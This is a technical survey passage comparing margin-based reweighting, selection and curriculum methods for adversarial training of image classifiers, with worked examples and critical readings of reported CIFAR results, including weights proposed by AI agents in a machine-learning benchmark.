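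Holtz, Weng and Mishne (2022), in *Learning Sample Reweighting for Accuracy and Adversarial Robustness*, object to probability margins for a similar reason: a difference between two probabilities need not match the true distance to the decision boundary, even for images very close to it. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, successful attacks often led to a class other than the runner-up on the clean image, and this happened more often in more robust networks. The natural margin takes only the runner-up into account, so it can miss a class that has a lower probability on the clean image but gains probability faster under attack.

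The natural margin compares the true class only with the runner-up on the clean image, but an attack may end in another class. Holtz and colleagues therefore record a separate margin for every class and train a small network to turn these margins into a weight. Their objection is weaker against scores taken after an attack, which compare the true class with the strongest other class at that point. It also doesn't show how often the natural margin misorders images, since the runner-up's margin may still predict vulnerability well when the attack ends in another class.

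### How well clean margins rank images

Ngnawé and colleagues measured how well clean logit margins rank images by their distance to the decision boundary. They used 32 adversarially trained networks, 19 for CIFAR-10 and 13 for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. For each test image, they computed the logit margin of the predicted class and estimated the distance to the boundary with the FAB attack. They then calculated the Kendall rank correlation between the two, which is 1 if the rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

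The correlation was between 0.68 and 0.85 for 30 of the networks. For a plain AT network it was 0.75, so the clean margin ordered about seven out of eight pairs of images correctly. The clean margin was also fairly good at detecting images that an attack could break within the usual budget. A threshold that caught 95% of these vulnerable images also wrongly flagged 23% of the robust ones.

The other two networks had correlations of only 0.28 and 0.43. Both were trained with methods that try to increase the distance to the boundary directly. One of these methods, max-margin training, searches for the shortest perturbation that succeeds. In these networks, a threshold that caught 95% of the vulnerable images also flagged more than 80% of the robust ones. A small additional network, trained on images with known distances, raised the correlations to 0.57 and 0.62, but finding those distances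 requires attacks.

These results suggest that the problem Holtz and colleagues describe is real but usually limited. The distances are upper bounds, but they seem accurate enough. On CIFAR-10, the share of correctly classified images with an estimated distance above 8/255 differed from AutoAttack accuracy by 1.3 percentage points on average. It is less certain that the ranking holds during a curriculum, which has to rank training images while the network is still changing. Ngnawé and colleagues tested finished networks on test images. The two exceptions also show that the training method can weaken the link between margin and distance.

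Asante, Tetteh and colleagues (2026), in *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection*, go further and argue against any score computed only at the original image. They prove that a classifier can have both an arbitrarily large margin and an arbitrarily large local Lipschitz constant at the same image. A large clean margin therefore doesn't guarantee stability, though the theorem doesn't show that trained networks often behave this way. A high Lipschitz constant doesn't prove that an attack will succeed either, since the margin may be larger than the change the attack causes in the classifier's output.

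Their alternative measures how much the logits change when the image does:

$$s(x) = \frac{\|z(x) - z(\tilde{x})\|_2}{\|x - \tilde{x}\|_2 + \eta}$$

Here $\tilde{x}$ is a randomly altered copy of the image, such as a flipped, cropped or partly erased one, and $\eta$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A high score means the image is unstable. Computing the score takes two forward passes and no attack. Asante and colleagues prove that the score never exceeds the local Lipschitz constant if the altered copy lies within the neighbourhood under study. A flip or crop usually changes pixels by far more than 8 levels, so the guarantee is of little use for the small changes an attack can make. The score also doesn't depend on the margin, so equally unstable images get the same score whether they are near the boundary or far from it.

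### How weak attacks overstate margins

Running an attack avoids some of these problems, but the estimated margin depends on the attack's strength. In practice, the amount by which an attack overstates the margin varies between images and between networks. This variation can change the ranking of examples, which a uniform error would preserve.

Wang and colleagues' results give a sense of how often PGD overestimates the margin. In their main comparison on ResNet-18, plain AT scored 48.91% under 100-step PGD and 44.90% under AutoAttack, while GAIRAT scored 54.81% and 33.35%. So for at least 21% of test images, the GAIRAT network still had a positive margin after PGD, even though AutoAttack could cause an error. The figure for plain AT was at least 4%. Training normally uses only about ten PGD steps, so its margin estimates are likely to be worse.

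If training makes PGD less effective on some images without making the model robust on them, their estimated margins rise and the curriculum gives them lower priority. The GAIRAT figures are consistent with this effect but don't prove that it occurred.

PGD can also overstate a margin because it normally maximises cross-entropy. Suppose one perturbation gives the true class a logit of 1.0 and the two wrong classes logits of 1.2 and −5.0. The network misclassifies the image, with a margin of −0.2 and a cross-entropy of 0.80. Another perturbation gives the same classes logits of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.9. The prediction is correct, with a margin of 0.1, but the cross-entropy is higher, at 1.03. An attack that maximised cross-entropy perfectly would choose the second perturbation, so the estimated margin would be positive for an image that is not robust.

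### Line-search PGD

Li and colleagues use the logit margin after an attack in C²R, their curriculum for dataset distillation, and convert it into a robust hinge. To reduce the cost, they replace ordinary PGD with line-search PGD, which stores the last perturbation for each image and uses it as the next starting point. Each time an image comes up, the attack works as follows:

1. It runs the current network on the image with the stored perturbation. If the loss has not fallen, it reuses that perturbation.
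2. If the loss has fallen, it makes one backward pass and takes the sign of the gradient as its direction.
3. It tries two or three step sizes in that direction, the standard one and one or two larger ones, and projects each result back into the budget. Each trial needs only a forward pass.
4. It keeps the trial with the highest loss.

The trials always include the standard step, so the result is at least as strong as one ordinary PGD step from the same starting point, but it may be weaker than a full PGD run. The method relies on the stored perturbation remaining a good starting point as the network changes, which is less likely when it changes quickly. Keeping a perturbation because its loss has not fallen can also make the attack miss a new, more damaging one.

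Li and colleagues compared the two attacks with ten synthetic images per class. Line-search PGD was 1.4 times faster, but it gave an average robust accuracy of 28.41% on CIFAR-10, compared with 28.63% for multi-step PGD. Its accuracy was also about 0.2 percentage points lower on each of three other datasets. This loss in accuracy is small given the time saved, and they conclude that C²R doesn't need an especially accurate attack as long as it puts the images in a meaningful order. However, they compared only the final accuracy, so it is unclear how closely the margins or rankings from the two attacks agree.

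## How to turn a margin into a loss weight

Cross-entropy already gives examples with small margins more influence on training. With two classes, the loss is $\log(1+e^{-g})$, where $g$ is the logit margin, and the gradient is proportional to

$$-\frac{dL}{dg} = \frac{1}{1+e^{g}}.$$

This factor is 0.88 at a margin of −2, 0.50 at 0 and 0.05 at 3, so even plain AT is a mild curriculum. The factor can't exceed 1, so it levels off as the margin falls below zero. At a margin of −10, it is only twice its value on the boundary.

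A margin-based curriculum multiplies each example's loss by a second weight. *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (GAIRAT) justifies this with the blocking effect described earlier. Older methods that emphasise hard examples, such as the focal loss, measure hardness by the network's loss or confidence, whereas GAIRAT uses the step count.

### GAIRAT's weight

GAIRAT converts the step count $\kappa$ into a weight with the hyperbolic tangent, which rises smoothly from −1 to 1:

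$$w = \frac{1 + \tanh\left(\lambda + 5\,(1 - 2\kappa/K)\right)}{2}$$

Here $K$ is the number of steps in the attack. The weight lies between 0 and 1 and falls as $\kappa$ rises, and $\lambda$ sets where it falls. With ten steps and $\lambda = -1$, a setting used in the paper's experiments, the weight is almost exactly 1 for an image that the network misclassifies without an attack. It is 0.88 at $\kappa = 3$, 0.50 at 4 and 0.12 at 5, and only 0.000006 for an image that the network still classifies correctly after the whole attack. The cat photograph used earlier has $\kappa = 10$, so it would contribute almost nothing to training, although its true robust margin is negative.

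A very large $\lambda$ makes all weights equal and turns GAIRAT into plain AT. In tests with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, lower values of $\lambda$ gave higher accuracy under 20-step PGD and lower accuracy on clean images.

The paper calls the best weight function an open question and tries two alternatives to tanh. One is linear, $1 - \kappa/(K+1)$, and never falls below 0.09 with ten steps. The other applies the sigmoid function, $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$, to the same argument as the tanh. All three reduced clean accuracy by a similar amount compared with plain AT, and the tanh version did best under PGD.

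Since $(1+\tanh u)/2 = \sigma(2u)$, the tanh weight is a sigmoid with twice the slope and twice the shift, so the comparison favoured the steeper curve. That advantage may not carry over to stronger attacks. The paper reports that both GAIRAT and plain AT fell to around 40% under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses the logit margin instead of cross-entropy.

### MAIL's weight and objectives

Wang and colleagues use a sigmoid of the probability margin $m_i$, normally measured at the end of the attack:

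$$w_i = \sigma\left(-\gamma\,(m_i - b)\right)$$

The offset $b$ is the margin at which the weight is one half. The slope $\gamma$ controls how quickly the weight changes around that point. A slope of zero gives every example the same weight. A very steep slope keeps the examples below $b$ and discards the rest, which is why Wang and colleagues call the function a softened form of sample selection. They write the offset as $\beta$, which they also use for the trade-off weight in TRADES.

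After dividing by the batch average, as described below, $w_i$ becomes the final weight $\omega_i$. MAIL-AT multiplies the adversarial cross-entropy by it:

$$\min_\theta \; -\sum_i \omega_i \log p_{y_i}(x_i + \delta_i)$$

MAIL-TRADES leaves the clean cross-entropy alone and weights the penalty for changing the prediction under attack:

$$\min_\theta \; \sum_i \left[-\log p_{y_i}(x_i) + \beta\,\omega_i\,\mathrm{KL}\left(p(x_i+\delta_i)\,\|\,p(x_i)\right)\right]$$

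In these formulas, $p(x)$ is the vector of softmax probabilities and $\beta$ is the TRADES trade-off parameter, which Wang and colleagues set to 5. Their KL term has the two distributions in the opposite order from the TRADES formula given earlier.

GAIRAT's version of TRADES weights the clean cross-entropy and leaves the KL term unweighted because, according to the paper, TRADES generates its adversarial examples without using labels, so the supervision comes mostly from the clean images. The choice matters most for an image that the network misclassifies without an attack. A larger weight on the cross-entropy directly pushes the network toward the correct label, whereas a larger weight on the KL term pushes the clean and adversarial predictions to agree, even if both are wrong, and leaves the correction to the unweighted cross-entropy.

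The 6.2-point advantage of probability margins over step counts with TRADES, reported earlier, may therefore come partly from which loss term received the weight.

### Weights within a batch

Both methods normalise the weights within each batch. In MAIL, for a batch of $M$ examples,

$$\omega_i = \frac{M\,w_i}{\sum_j w_j},$$

so the average weight is 1, as in plain AT. GAIRAT divides by the same sum without multiplying by $M$, which gives the same relative weights. Normalisation stops the curriculum from changing the overall scale of the loss. It also means that an example's final weight depends on the rest of its batch.

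Wang and colleagues use a slope of 10 and an offset of −0.5 for their MAIL-AT objective, and a slope of 2 and an offset of 0 for MAIL-TRADES. The table applies both settings to a batch of four examples. The second column shows the factor that cross-entropy already supplies, calculated as $(1-m)/2$ for two classes.

| Probability margin | Cross-entropy factor | MAIL-AT weight | MAIL-AT weight × factor | MAIL-TRADES weight |
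|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | 0.90 | 2.62 | 2.36 | 1.48 |
| −0.5 | 0.75 | 1.37 | 1.03 | 1.30 |
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.007 | 0.003 | 0.80 |
| 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.00005 | 0.00001 | 0.41 |

MAIL-AT gives almost no weight to the example at 0.1, although it is correctly classified by only a narrow margin. This example supplies about 20% of the sum of the cross-entropy factors under plain AT, but about 0.1% with MAIL-AT's weights. Wang and colleagues argue that examples near the boundary should get more weight than safe ones, and that misclassified examples should get the most. The steep setting preserves that order, but the model then trains almost entirely on examples that the attack has pushed well past the boundary. Even an example exactly on the boundary gets less than 1% of the maximum weight before normalisation.

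A steep slope also magnifies errors in the margin estimate. The short attack on the cat photograph gave a probability margin of 0.10, but the worst perturbation within the budget gives −0.14. Using the correct margin would multiply the cat's unnormalised weight by 11 in MAIL-AT but by only 1.3 in MAIL-TRADES.

Normalisation can concentrate the weight heavily on a few examples when hard examples are rare. Suppose a batch of 128 contains one example with a margin of −0.8 and 127 with margins of 0.6. With MAIL-AT's settings, the single hard example gets a weight of 127.7 out of a total of 128. With MAIL-TRADES's settings, it gets 3.5. If that example were mislabelled, almost all of MAIL-AT's update would go towards fitting the wrong label. Wang and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that their method may be more vulnerable to mislabelled data than ordinary adversarial training.

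The sigmoid at least has an upper limit, whereas the exponential weight in Zeng and colleagues' margin-weighted training, $e^{-\alpha m}$, keeps growing as the margin falls. If $\alpha$ were also 10, the example at −0.8 would get 20 times the weight of the one at −0.5, compared with 1.9 times under MAIL-AT.

### How much the shape matters

Wang and colleagues compared three weight functions by adding each to TRADES, using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and averaging five runs.

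| Weight function | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 80.17% | 52.23% | 43.40% |
| Step | 81.11% | 53.53% | 50.30% |
| Sigmoid | 81.84% | 53.68% | 50.60% |

The hinge result shows the effect of the weighting's direction more than its shape. The paper's formula, $\max(0, \gamma(m_i - b))$, gives the robustness penalty zero weight on every example with a margin below the offset and the most weight on the safest examples, which is a margin-based curriculum in reverse. The formula is probably not a misprint, because Wang and colleagues attribute the poor result to the function ignoring examples below the offset. This weighting lowered accuracy under AutoAttack by about 7 percentage points compared with the sigmoid, and plain TRADES, at 48.10%, fell between the two.

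The step function is a better comparison. It gives a weight of 0.8 to examples at or below the offset and 0.2 to the others, a ratio of four to one. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was within 0.3 points of the sigmoid's, with a standard deviation between runs of about 0.2 points for each. The sigmoid's finer ranking therefore seems to have added little. With a slope of 2, the sigmoid's largest possible weight is only 7.4 times its smallest, so both functions vary the weights only moderately. Because the comparison did not include a steep sigmoid, it doesn't show whether MAIL-AT's setting would help or harm TRADES.

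### Weights learned from held-out data

In BiLAW, the method of Holtz and colleagues, a small network learns the weights, so nobody has to choose a formula. Its input is the list of class margins mentioned earlier, with one entry for each class $j$:

$$\Delta_j = p_y - p_j$$

The entry for the true class is zero, so the list also identifies that class. The weighting network has one hidden layer of 128 units and ends in a sigmoid, and the method normalises its outputs within each batch. It learns from images held out of the classifier's training set. Each round of training has three steps:

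1. A trial update changes a copy of the classifier, using adversarial examples from the training batch and the current weights.
2. The method attacks a batch of held-out images with the trial classifier and computes the average loss, with equal weights. It then follows the gradient back through the trial update to the weighting network, and adjusts that network to reduce the held-out loss.
3. The classifier returns to its state before the trial and makes the real update with the new weights.

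A short calculation shows which examples gain weight. Let $h_i$ be the parameter gradient of the loss on training example $i$, and $H$ the average gradient on the held-out images. An update with learning rate $\eta$ changes the held-out loss by approximately

$$-\eta \sum_i \omega_i\, H^{\top} h_i.$$

If $H^{\top} h_i$ is positive, learning from example $i$ also helps on the held-out images, so the method tends to raise its weight. If the product is negative, the method tends to lower the weight. The rule has no built-in priority for small-margin examples.

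The learned weights were nevertheless higher for difficult images. On CIFAR-10, birds, cats and other animals had high weights more often than ships and cars did, and were also more often misclassified under attack. Test images with high weights often showed unusual poses, cluttered backgrounds or several objects. This supports giving priority to hard images, because the preference came from held-out performance. But the evidence consists of weight distributions and selected pictures, so it doesn't show how steep the learned function is or whether it gives more weight to examples near the boundary than to those with the lowest margins.

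Holtz and colleagues tested the method on a large network, WRN-32-10. In the table, "direct" means that each example's weight is proportional to $H^{\top} h_i$, without a weighting network.

| Training method | Weights | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT | Equal | 85.9% | 52.0% | 48.0% |
| AT | Direct | 86.6% | 52.8% | 42.9% |
| AT | Weighting network | 87.4% | 57.2% | 51.4% |
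| TRADES | Equal | 83.1% | 53.9% | 52.1% |
| TRADES | Weighting network | 87.1% | 57.4% | 53.6% |

The weighting network improved every score. Direct weights did much worse under AutoAttack, possibly because a gradient comparison from a single batch is noisy. A weighting network has to give similar weights to examples with similar margins, which averages out some of that noise.

The gain over TRADES under AutoAttack is less certain than the gain in clean accuracy. The difference was 1.5 points, but Holtz and colleagues ran AutoAttack on 1,000 images, for which the standard error is about 1.6 points. They also set aside 1,000 training images to decide when to stop training BiLAW. If the baselines trained to the end, some of the gain could come from early stopping, which limits robust overfitting.

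On CIFAR-100, BiLAW with TRADES scored 27.2% under AutoAttack, compared with 26.9% for TRADES with equal weights. Holtz and colleagues also list 24.8% for MAIL-TRADES, taken from earlier published results. That figure matches the score Wang and colleagues obtained with a ResNet-18, a much smaller network, so the gap between MAIL-TRADES and BiLAW is weak evidence about the effect of learned weights.

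Learning the weights also takes a lot of computation. Each round requires attacking a training batch and a held-out batch of the same size, and computing a gradient through the trial update. A fixed formula such as MAIL's adds almost no computation after the attack.

### A weight with a minimum

A more recent weight function comes from an AI agent. Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MLS-Bench*, test whether AI agents can invent machine-learning methods. One of the benchmark's 140 tasks is to write an adversarial training procedure that improves robust accuracy while preserving clean accuracy. An agent running GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, used the following weight, calculated from the clean image:

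$$w = 0.35 + 0.65\,\max\left(1 - p_y(x),\; \sigma(-g(x))\right)$$

The formula appears to combine low confidence with a small logit margin, but the margin never affects the result. If $k$ is the strongest wrong class, then

$$\sigma(-g) = \frac{p_k}{p_y + p_k} \le 1 - p_y,$$

because $1-p_y$ also counts the probability of all the other wrong classes. The maximum is therefore always $1-p_y$, and the weight simplifies to $1 - 0.65\,p_y(x)$. For the clean cat photograph, $1-p_y$ is 0.19 and $\sigma(-g)$ is 0.18, which gives a weight of 0.48.

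The weight always lies between 0.35 and 1, so the hardest example can have at most 2.9 times the weight of the easiest. If the four margins in the batch above were clean margins in a two-class problem, the weights would be 0.94, 0.84, 0.64 and 0.48. The example with margin 0.6, which MAIL-AT almost discards, would have about half the weight of the hardest one.

The agent applied the weight to two adversarial loss terms. One is a cross-entropy whose target lies between the true label and the network's prediction on the clean input. The other is a smooth penalty on small logit margins. The agent also added this penalty to the attack's objective. The logit margin therefore influences training, but not through the weight.

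Lyu and colleagues score each task on a scale where the worst human-designed baseline gets 0 and the best gets about 50. Across the eight tasks on trustworthy machine learning, the GPT-5.4 agent averaged 39.4 and the best human-designed methods averaged 45.6. Those tasks also cover attacks, privacy and the removal of learned information, so the average doesn't measure how well this weight works.

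An agent running Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus tried a weight without a minimum, $1 - p_y(x+\delta)$, on both the adversarial cross-entropy and the KL term. Among the methods from five AI models, it performed best on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 but worst on MNIST, an easy dataset of handwritten digits. It also used a different attack and loss from the GPT-5.4 method, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of the minimum weight. The benchmark's expert reviewers believe the weighting caused the poor MNIST result by making training unstable on easy data. Another possible explanation is that most MNIST examples soon become easy even under attack, so without a minimum their adversarial losses contribute almost nothing to training.

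## How to select or order examples by margin, and when to start

A weighting method such as MAIL runs a full attack on every image and then gives many of the resulting examples almost no weight. Selection avoids this waste by first choosing which images to attack. A curriculum can also sort the examples from hard to easy. All three approaches need a rule for when to start, because margins are not informative at the beginning of training.

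### Selective Adversarial Training

Ye and colleagues call their selection method Selective Adversarial Training. For each batch of images, it works as follows:

1. It runs the network on the clean images and computes each logit margin $g(x)$.
2. It gives each image a score of $1/(|g(x)| + c)$, where $c$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Dividing by the sum of the scores turns them into sampling probabilities.
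3. It draws a quarter of the batch at random, using these probabilities.
4. It runs ten-step PGD on the drawn images only.
5. It updates the network on the sum of an adversarial loss and a clean loss:

$$L = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} \mathrm{CE}(f(x_i+\delta_i), y_i) + \frac{\lambda}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} \mathrm{CE}(f(x_i), y_i)$$

Here $S$ is the set of drawn images, $B$ is the batch size and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the clean loss. The adversarial loss is an average over the drawn images, so its total weight doesn't fall when the method attacks fewer of them. The clean loss covers the whole batch, including the drawn images, and is meant to preserve clean accuracy and keep the network from overfitting to the attacked subset.

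The absolute value in the score has a large effect. The table compares, for a batch of five images, this rule with a hypothetical one that samples in proportion to the hinge, $\max(0, 1-g)$.

| Clean logit margin | Chance on the first draw, inverse margin | Chance on the first draw, hinge |
|---|---|---|
| −4.0 | 1.5% | 68.5% |
| −0.2 | 29.7% | 16.4% |
| 0.1 | 59.4% | 12.3% |
| 0.8 | 7.4% | 2.7% |
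| 3.0 | 2.0% | 0% |

The inverse-margin rule favours images near the boundary, while the hinge favours those with the lowest margins. Under the inverse-margin rule, the badly misclassified image at −4.0 is less likely to be picked than the safest image in the batch. This helps if the image is mislabelled, but hurts if it is a rare case that the network could still learn.

However, this rule measures closeness from the clean image, as GAIRAT's step count does, so it tends to pass over images whose robust margins are near zero. Such an image has a clean margin about equal to the most the attack can remove. If that amount is 1.5, the image is one fifteenth as likely to be selected as the image with a clean margin of 0.1.

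### Doubts about the CIFAR-10 results

Ye and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18. They tried a second rule, gradient matching, which favours images whose parameter gradients point in the same direction as the batch average.

| Images attacked in training | Clean | 40-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.27% | 11.55% |
| Random quarter | 71.28% | 30.23% |
| Quarter chosen by gradient matching | 73.48% | 32.19% |
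| Quarter chosen by margin | 79.32% | 40.25% |
| All | 78.73% | 38.02% |

If the results are taken at face value, attacking the quarter of images selected by margin works better than attacking all of them, and much better than attacking a random quarter. On MNIST, margin selection matched full PGD (91.25% against 91.14%) but beat random selection by only 2.3 percentage points.

The CIFAR-10 figures are questionable. The paper says it tests with 20-step PGD and AutoAttack, but its tables report only 40-step PGD. GAIRAT's results showed that a PGD score alone can be very misleading for a margin-based method.

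The score of 11.55% for the network trained without attacks is also suspicious, because such networks normally have almost no robustness at this budget. A comparable network scored 0.00% under 50-step PGD in the experiments of Asante and colleagues. Either the attack was weaker than its name suggests or gradient masking hindered it, and either problem could inflate the other scores in the table.

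The baselines look weak too. Wang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with plain AT, and even under a 100-step attack it scored about 11 points higher than the full PGD baseline here, and well above the margin-selected network. The random-quarter network lost 7 points of clean accuracy compared with full PGD, although attacking fewer images usually raises clean accuracy. That run may have gone badly, in which case the 10-point advantage of margin selection over random selection is overstated.

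The selective method cut the measured training time from 255.62 to 198.53 minutes, a 22% reduction that Ye and colleagues describe as nearly twofold. Full PGD needs about 11 forward and backward passes per image, ten for the attack and one for the update. The selective method needs the equivalent of about 3.75, with 2.5 for attacks, 1 for the clean loss and 0.25 for the adversarial loss. Based on these counts, training should take about a third as long as with full PGD.

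### An independent test of margin selection

Asante and colleagues used the margin rule as a baseline for their own selection method, which attacks the images with the highest instability scores. The table gives their results under 50-step PGD, averaged over three runs, when each selection method attacked 30% of every batch. The Tiny-ImageNet dataset has 200 classes.

| Selection | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
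|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 31.0% | 8.7% | 7.8% |
| Margin | 31.5% | 13.4% | 6.1% |
| Instability | 37.9% | 18.7% | 13.7% |
| All images attacked | 36.1% | 14.2% | 8.8% |

Margin selection had no clear advantage over random selection on CIFAR-10, where both reached about 32% when they attacked only 20% of each batch. It was clearly better than random selection on CIFAR-100 and worse on Tiny-ImageNet. It did not match full PGD on any of the three datasets.

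These results are also limited, because Asante and colleagues were testing a rival to their own method and did not use AutoAttack either. Their timings are hard to interpret. Margin selection took about 99 minutes on CIFAR-10, compared with 19 for full PGD, but computing a clean margin takes only one forward pass, so the slowdown probably comes from the implementation. Their own method took 16 minutes, only 14% less than full PGD.

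### Fixed subsets chosen by entropy

An earlier study, with stronger tests, also found little benefit in choosing hard images over random ones. Losch, Omran and colleagues (2024), in *On Adversarial Training Without Perturbing All Examples*, chose the images before adversarial training began. They first trained an ordinary, non-robust network and computed the entropy of its predictions for each training image,

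$$H(x) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k,$$

averaged over snapshots from every epoch. Entropy is high when the network spreads its probability over several classes. It is low when the network is confident, even if the prediction is wrong, so in this respect it resembles the inverse-margin score more than the hinge. Losch and colleagues then attacked only the highest-ranked images throughout training and never attacked the others. In Selective Adversarial Training, by contrast, every image has a new chance in each epoch.

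Their main experiments used an $\ell_2$ budget, which limits the overall length of the perturbation instead of the change to each colour value. They measured robustness with AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, attacking the hardest images gave these results:

| Images attacked | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 91.9% | 52.1% |
| 15,000 | 90.5% | 63.3% |
| 25,000 | 89.4% | 66.3% |
| All 50,000 | 89.2% | 69.0% |

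Losch and colleagues found that attacking half the images was enough to come within 3 points of full adversarial training. But random subsets did about as well as the hardest images at every subset size, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a 200-class subset of ImageNet. Only the easiest images did much worse. They conclude that closeness to the decision boundary probably plays a minor role, and suggest that the diversity of the attacked images matters more.

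This may be because a random subset already contains enough hard images, so leaving them out does harm but adding more brings little benefit. The choice of entropy does not seem to be the reason, because on CIFAR-100, with 25,000 attacked images, entropy gave 38.0% and two other measures of difficulty gave 38.1% and 38.8%. All of these rankings were fixed in advance, so ranking by current robust margins might still do better, although the independent CIFAR-10 test of current clean margins showed no such advantage.

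Small subsets can work because robustness spreads to images that were never attacked in training. When Losch and colleagues attacked only the cats in CIFAR-10, the network reached 37.8% robust accuracy on the other nine classes. Attacking only cars gave 17.1%, while a network trained without attacks had almost none. Cats are the hardest class and cars among the easiest, so difficulty affects how far robustness spreads. When they selected whole classes, starting with the hardest beat random choice on CIFAR-10, but random choice did about as well on the two larger datasets.

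The selection can also be updated every few epochs, rather than made once or redrawn for every batch. *Do we need entire training data for adversarial training?* (2023) proposes reselecting the images most prone to attack every four epochs, because the decision boundary keeps moving.

### Sorting from hard to easy

In C²R, the curriculum for dataset distillation, Li and colleagues sort the attacked examples by estimated robust hinge, from highest to lowest. They build batches in that order, although their published algorithm sorts only within each sampled batch. The curriculum adds no weights or extra loss term.

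Sorting changes the order in which training uses examples, but each example, hard or easy, still contributes to one update per pass through the data. This conflicts with Li and colleagues' claim that this schedule concentrates updates on low-margin examples.

A short calculation shows how much the order can matter. Let $u_A$ and $u_B$ be the loss gradients of two examples at the starting parameters, and $Q_A$ and $Q_B$ the matrices of second derivatives. With learning rate $\eta$, an update on A followed by one on B changes the parameters by approximately

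$$-\eta\,(u_A + u_B) + \eta^2\, Q_B\, u_A.$$

Reversing the order changes only the last term, which becomes $\eta^2 Q_A u_B$, while doubling the weight of A adds $-\eta u_A$. Order therefore has a much smaller effect than weight when the learning rate is small.

Suppose a model has one parameter $\theta$ and is trained with a learning rate of 0.1 on two examples. The hard example has loss $\frac{1}{2}(\theta-1)^2$, minimized at 1, and the easy example has loss $\frac{1}{2}(\theta+1)^2$, minimized at −1. If every pass uses the hard example first, $\theta$ settles at about −0.05 at the end of each pass. If the easy example comes first, it settles at about 0.05. If the hard example comes first but has a weight of 1.5 and the easy one has a weight of 0.5, $\theta$ settles at about 0.48. Putting the hard example first without changing the weights slightly favors the easy one, because the easy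 example provides the last update. The small effect of order agrees with the finding of *When Do Curricula Work?* that order makes little difference in ordinary training.

Sorting changes which examples share a batch, and this can matter for a loss that compares examples within a batch, as C²R's contrastive loss does. Sorting can also undo a weighting scheme that normalises weights within each batch, as MAIL does. A batch in which every margin is −0.8 gives each example a weight of 1, and so does a batch in which every margin is 0.6. If sorting has grouped similar margins together, the weights have almost no effect. A method that combines sorting with MAIL's weighting would need to normalise the weights over the whole dataset.

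An ordered schedule becomes a form of weighting if it also repeats or drops examples. Using the hardest half twice and the easiest half once gives the hard examples twice the weight, and stopping every pass before it reaches the easiest examples gives them a weight of zero. Selection also weights examples, on average. If Selective Adversarial Training attacks one image twice as often as another, the first contributes to twice as many adversarial updates. Selection takes less computation than attacking every example and applying weights, but it makes each update noisier.

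### Burn-in

At the start of training, a network gives each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes a probability of roughly 10%, so all the margins are small. Their ranking depends mainly on the random starting parameters. The inverse-margin rule is especially sensitive to this randomness, since an image with a margin of 0.01 gets five times the score of an image with a margin of 0.05.

Wang and colleagues warn that weights based on early margins can mislead training and that the resulting errors can accumulate. MAIL therefore sets every weight to 1 for a burn-in period of 74 epochs (passes through the data). It switches to margin-based weights at epoch 75, when the learning rate first drops. Ye and colleagues use a burn-in of only two epochs, during which their method draws the images to attack uniformly at random. They do not compare this length with any other.

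There is more reason to delay the start with MAIL than with Selective Adversarial Training. MAIL's steeper setting can almost remove an example from an update, so an error in the ranking has a large effect. Selective Adversarial Training includes every image in the clean loss, and its random draw gives even low-scoring images some chance of being attacked. Both methods compute new margins for every batch, which limits how long a single error can last.

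The first drop in the learning rate is a reasonable time to start. In the GAIRAT experiments, the number of images that were hard to attack jumped at such a drop, so margins should separate the images better afterwards. Robust overfitting is also worse at that stage. Losch and colleagues note that robust accuracy on held-out images typically peaks after a drop in the learning rate, so they stop training at the peak. MAIL's results show the effect of reweighting late in training, when it may work partly by changing how the network overfits. They provide no evidence that favouring small margins helps from the beginning.

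### Methods that go from easy to hard

Other methods begin with weak attacks and strengthen them during training. They control how far each image moves under attack instead of which images get priority.

The simplest version, Curriculum Adversarial Training (2018), gradually raises the number of PGD steps. Sitawarin, Chakraborty and Wagner (2021) report in *SAT* that this schedule was not effective alone and needed other techniques, such as quantization, which rounds values to a limited set of levels. They also found that the method suffered from gradient masking, and left it out of their comparison.

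Friendly adversarial training makes the attack's length depend on the image. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020) argue in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* that full PGD can push an image so far past the boundary that it lands among the images of another class. The network then has to learn different labels for inputs that it represents in nearly the same way. In a small network trained on two CIFAR-10 classes, 20-step PGD mixed the two classes in an intermediate layer, while an attack that stopped at the first error left them mostly separate.

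Their attack checks the prediction before each step. Once the network makes an error, the attack takes at most $\tau$ more steps. With $\tau = 0$, it stops as soon as it succeeds, and with $\tau$ equal to the maximum number of steps, it is ordinary PGD. Images that the network keeps classifying correctly still receive the full number of steps. The difficulty rises without a fixed schedule because a more robust network takes more steps to fool.

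Zhang and colleagues also prove that their objective is an upper bound on robust error. The bound requires only a loss of at least 1 on every misclassified input, so it doesn't show that milder examples produce a more robust network.

Sitawarin and colleagues limit the attack by the network's confidence in its error. In the better of their two methods, PGD continues only while

$$\max_{k \ne y} p_k(x+\delta) - p_y(x+\delta) \le \lambda.$$

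The left side is the probability margin with its sign reversed, so $\lambda$ controls how far below zero the margin may go. At $\lambda = 0$ the attack stops when it crosses the boundary, and at $\lambda = 1$ it is ordinary PGD. One of their schedules raises $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 between epochs 30 and 70 of a 100-epoch run. With two classes, this limit caps each example's cross-entropy at $-\log((1-\lambda)/2)$, apart from any overshoot in the last step. The cap is 0.69 at $\lambda = 0$, 1.39 at $\lambda = 0.5$ and infinite at $\lambda = 1$.

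The table compares both methods with plain AT, whose scores are in brackets. The figures for friendly adversarial training come from Wang and colleagues.

| Method | Dataset | Network | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly | CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 87.97% (84.86%) | 43.90% (44.90%) |
| Friendly | CIFAR-10 | WRN-32-10 | 89.70% (87.80%) | 47.48% (48.46%) |
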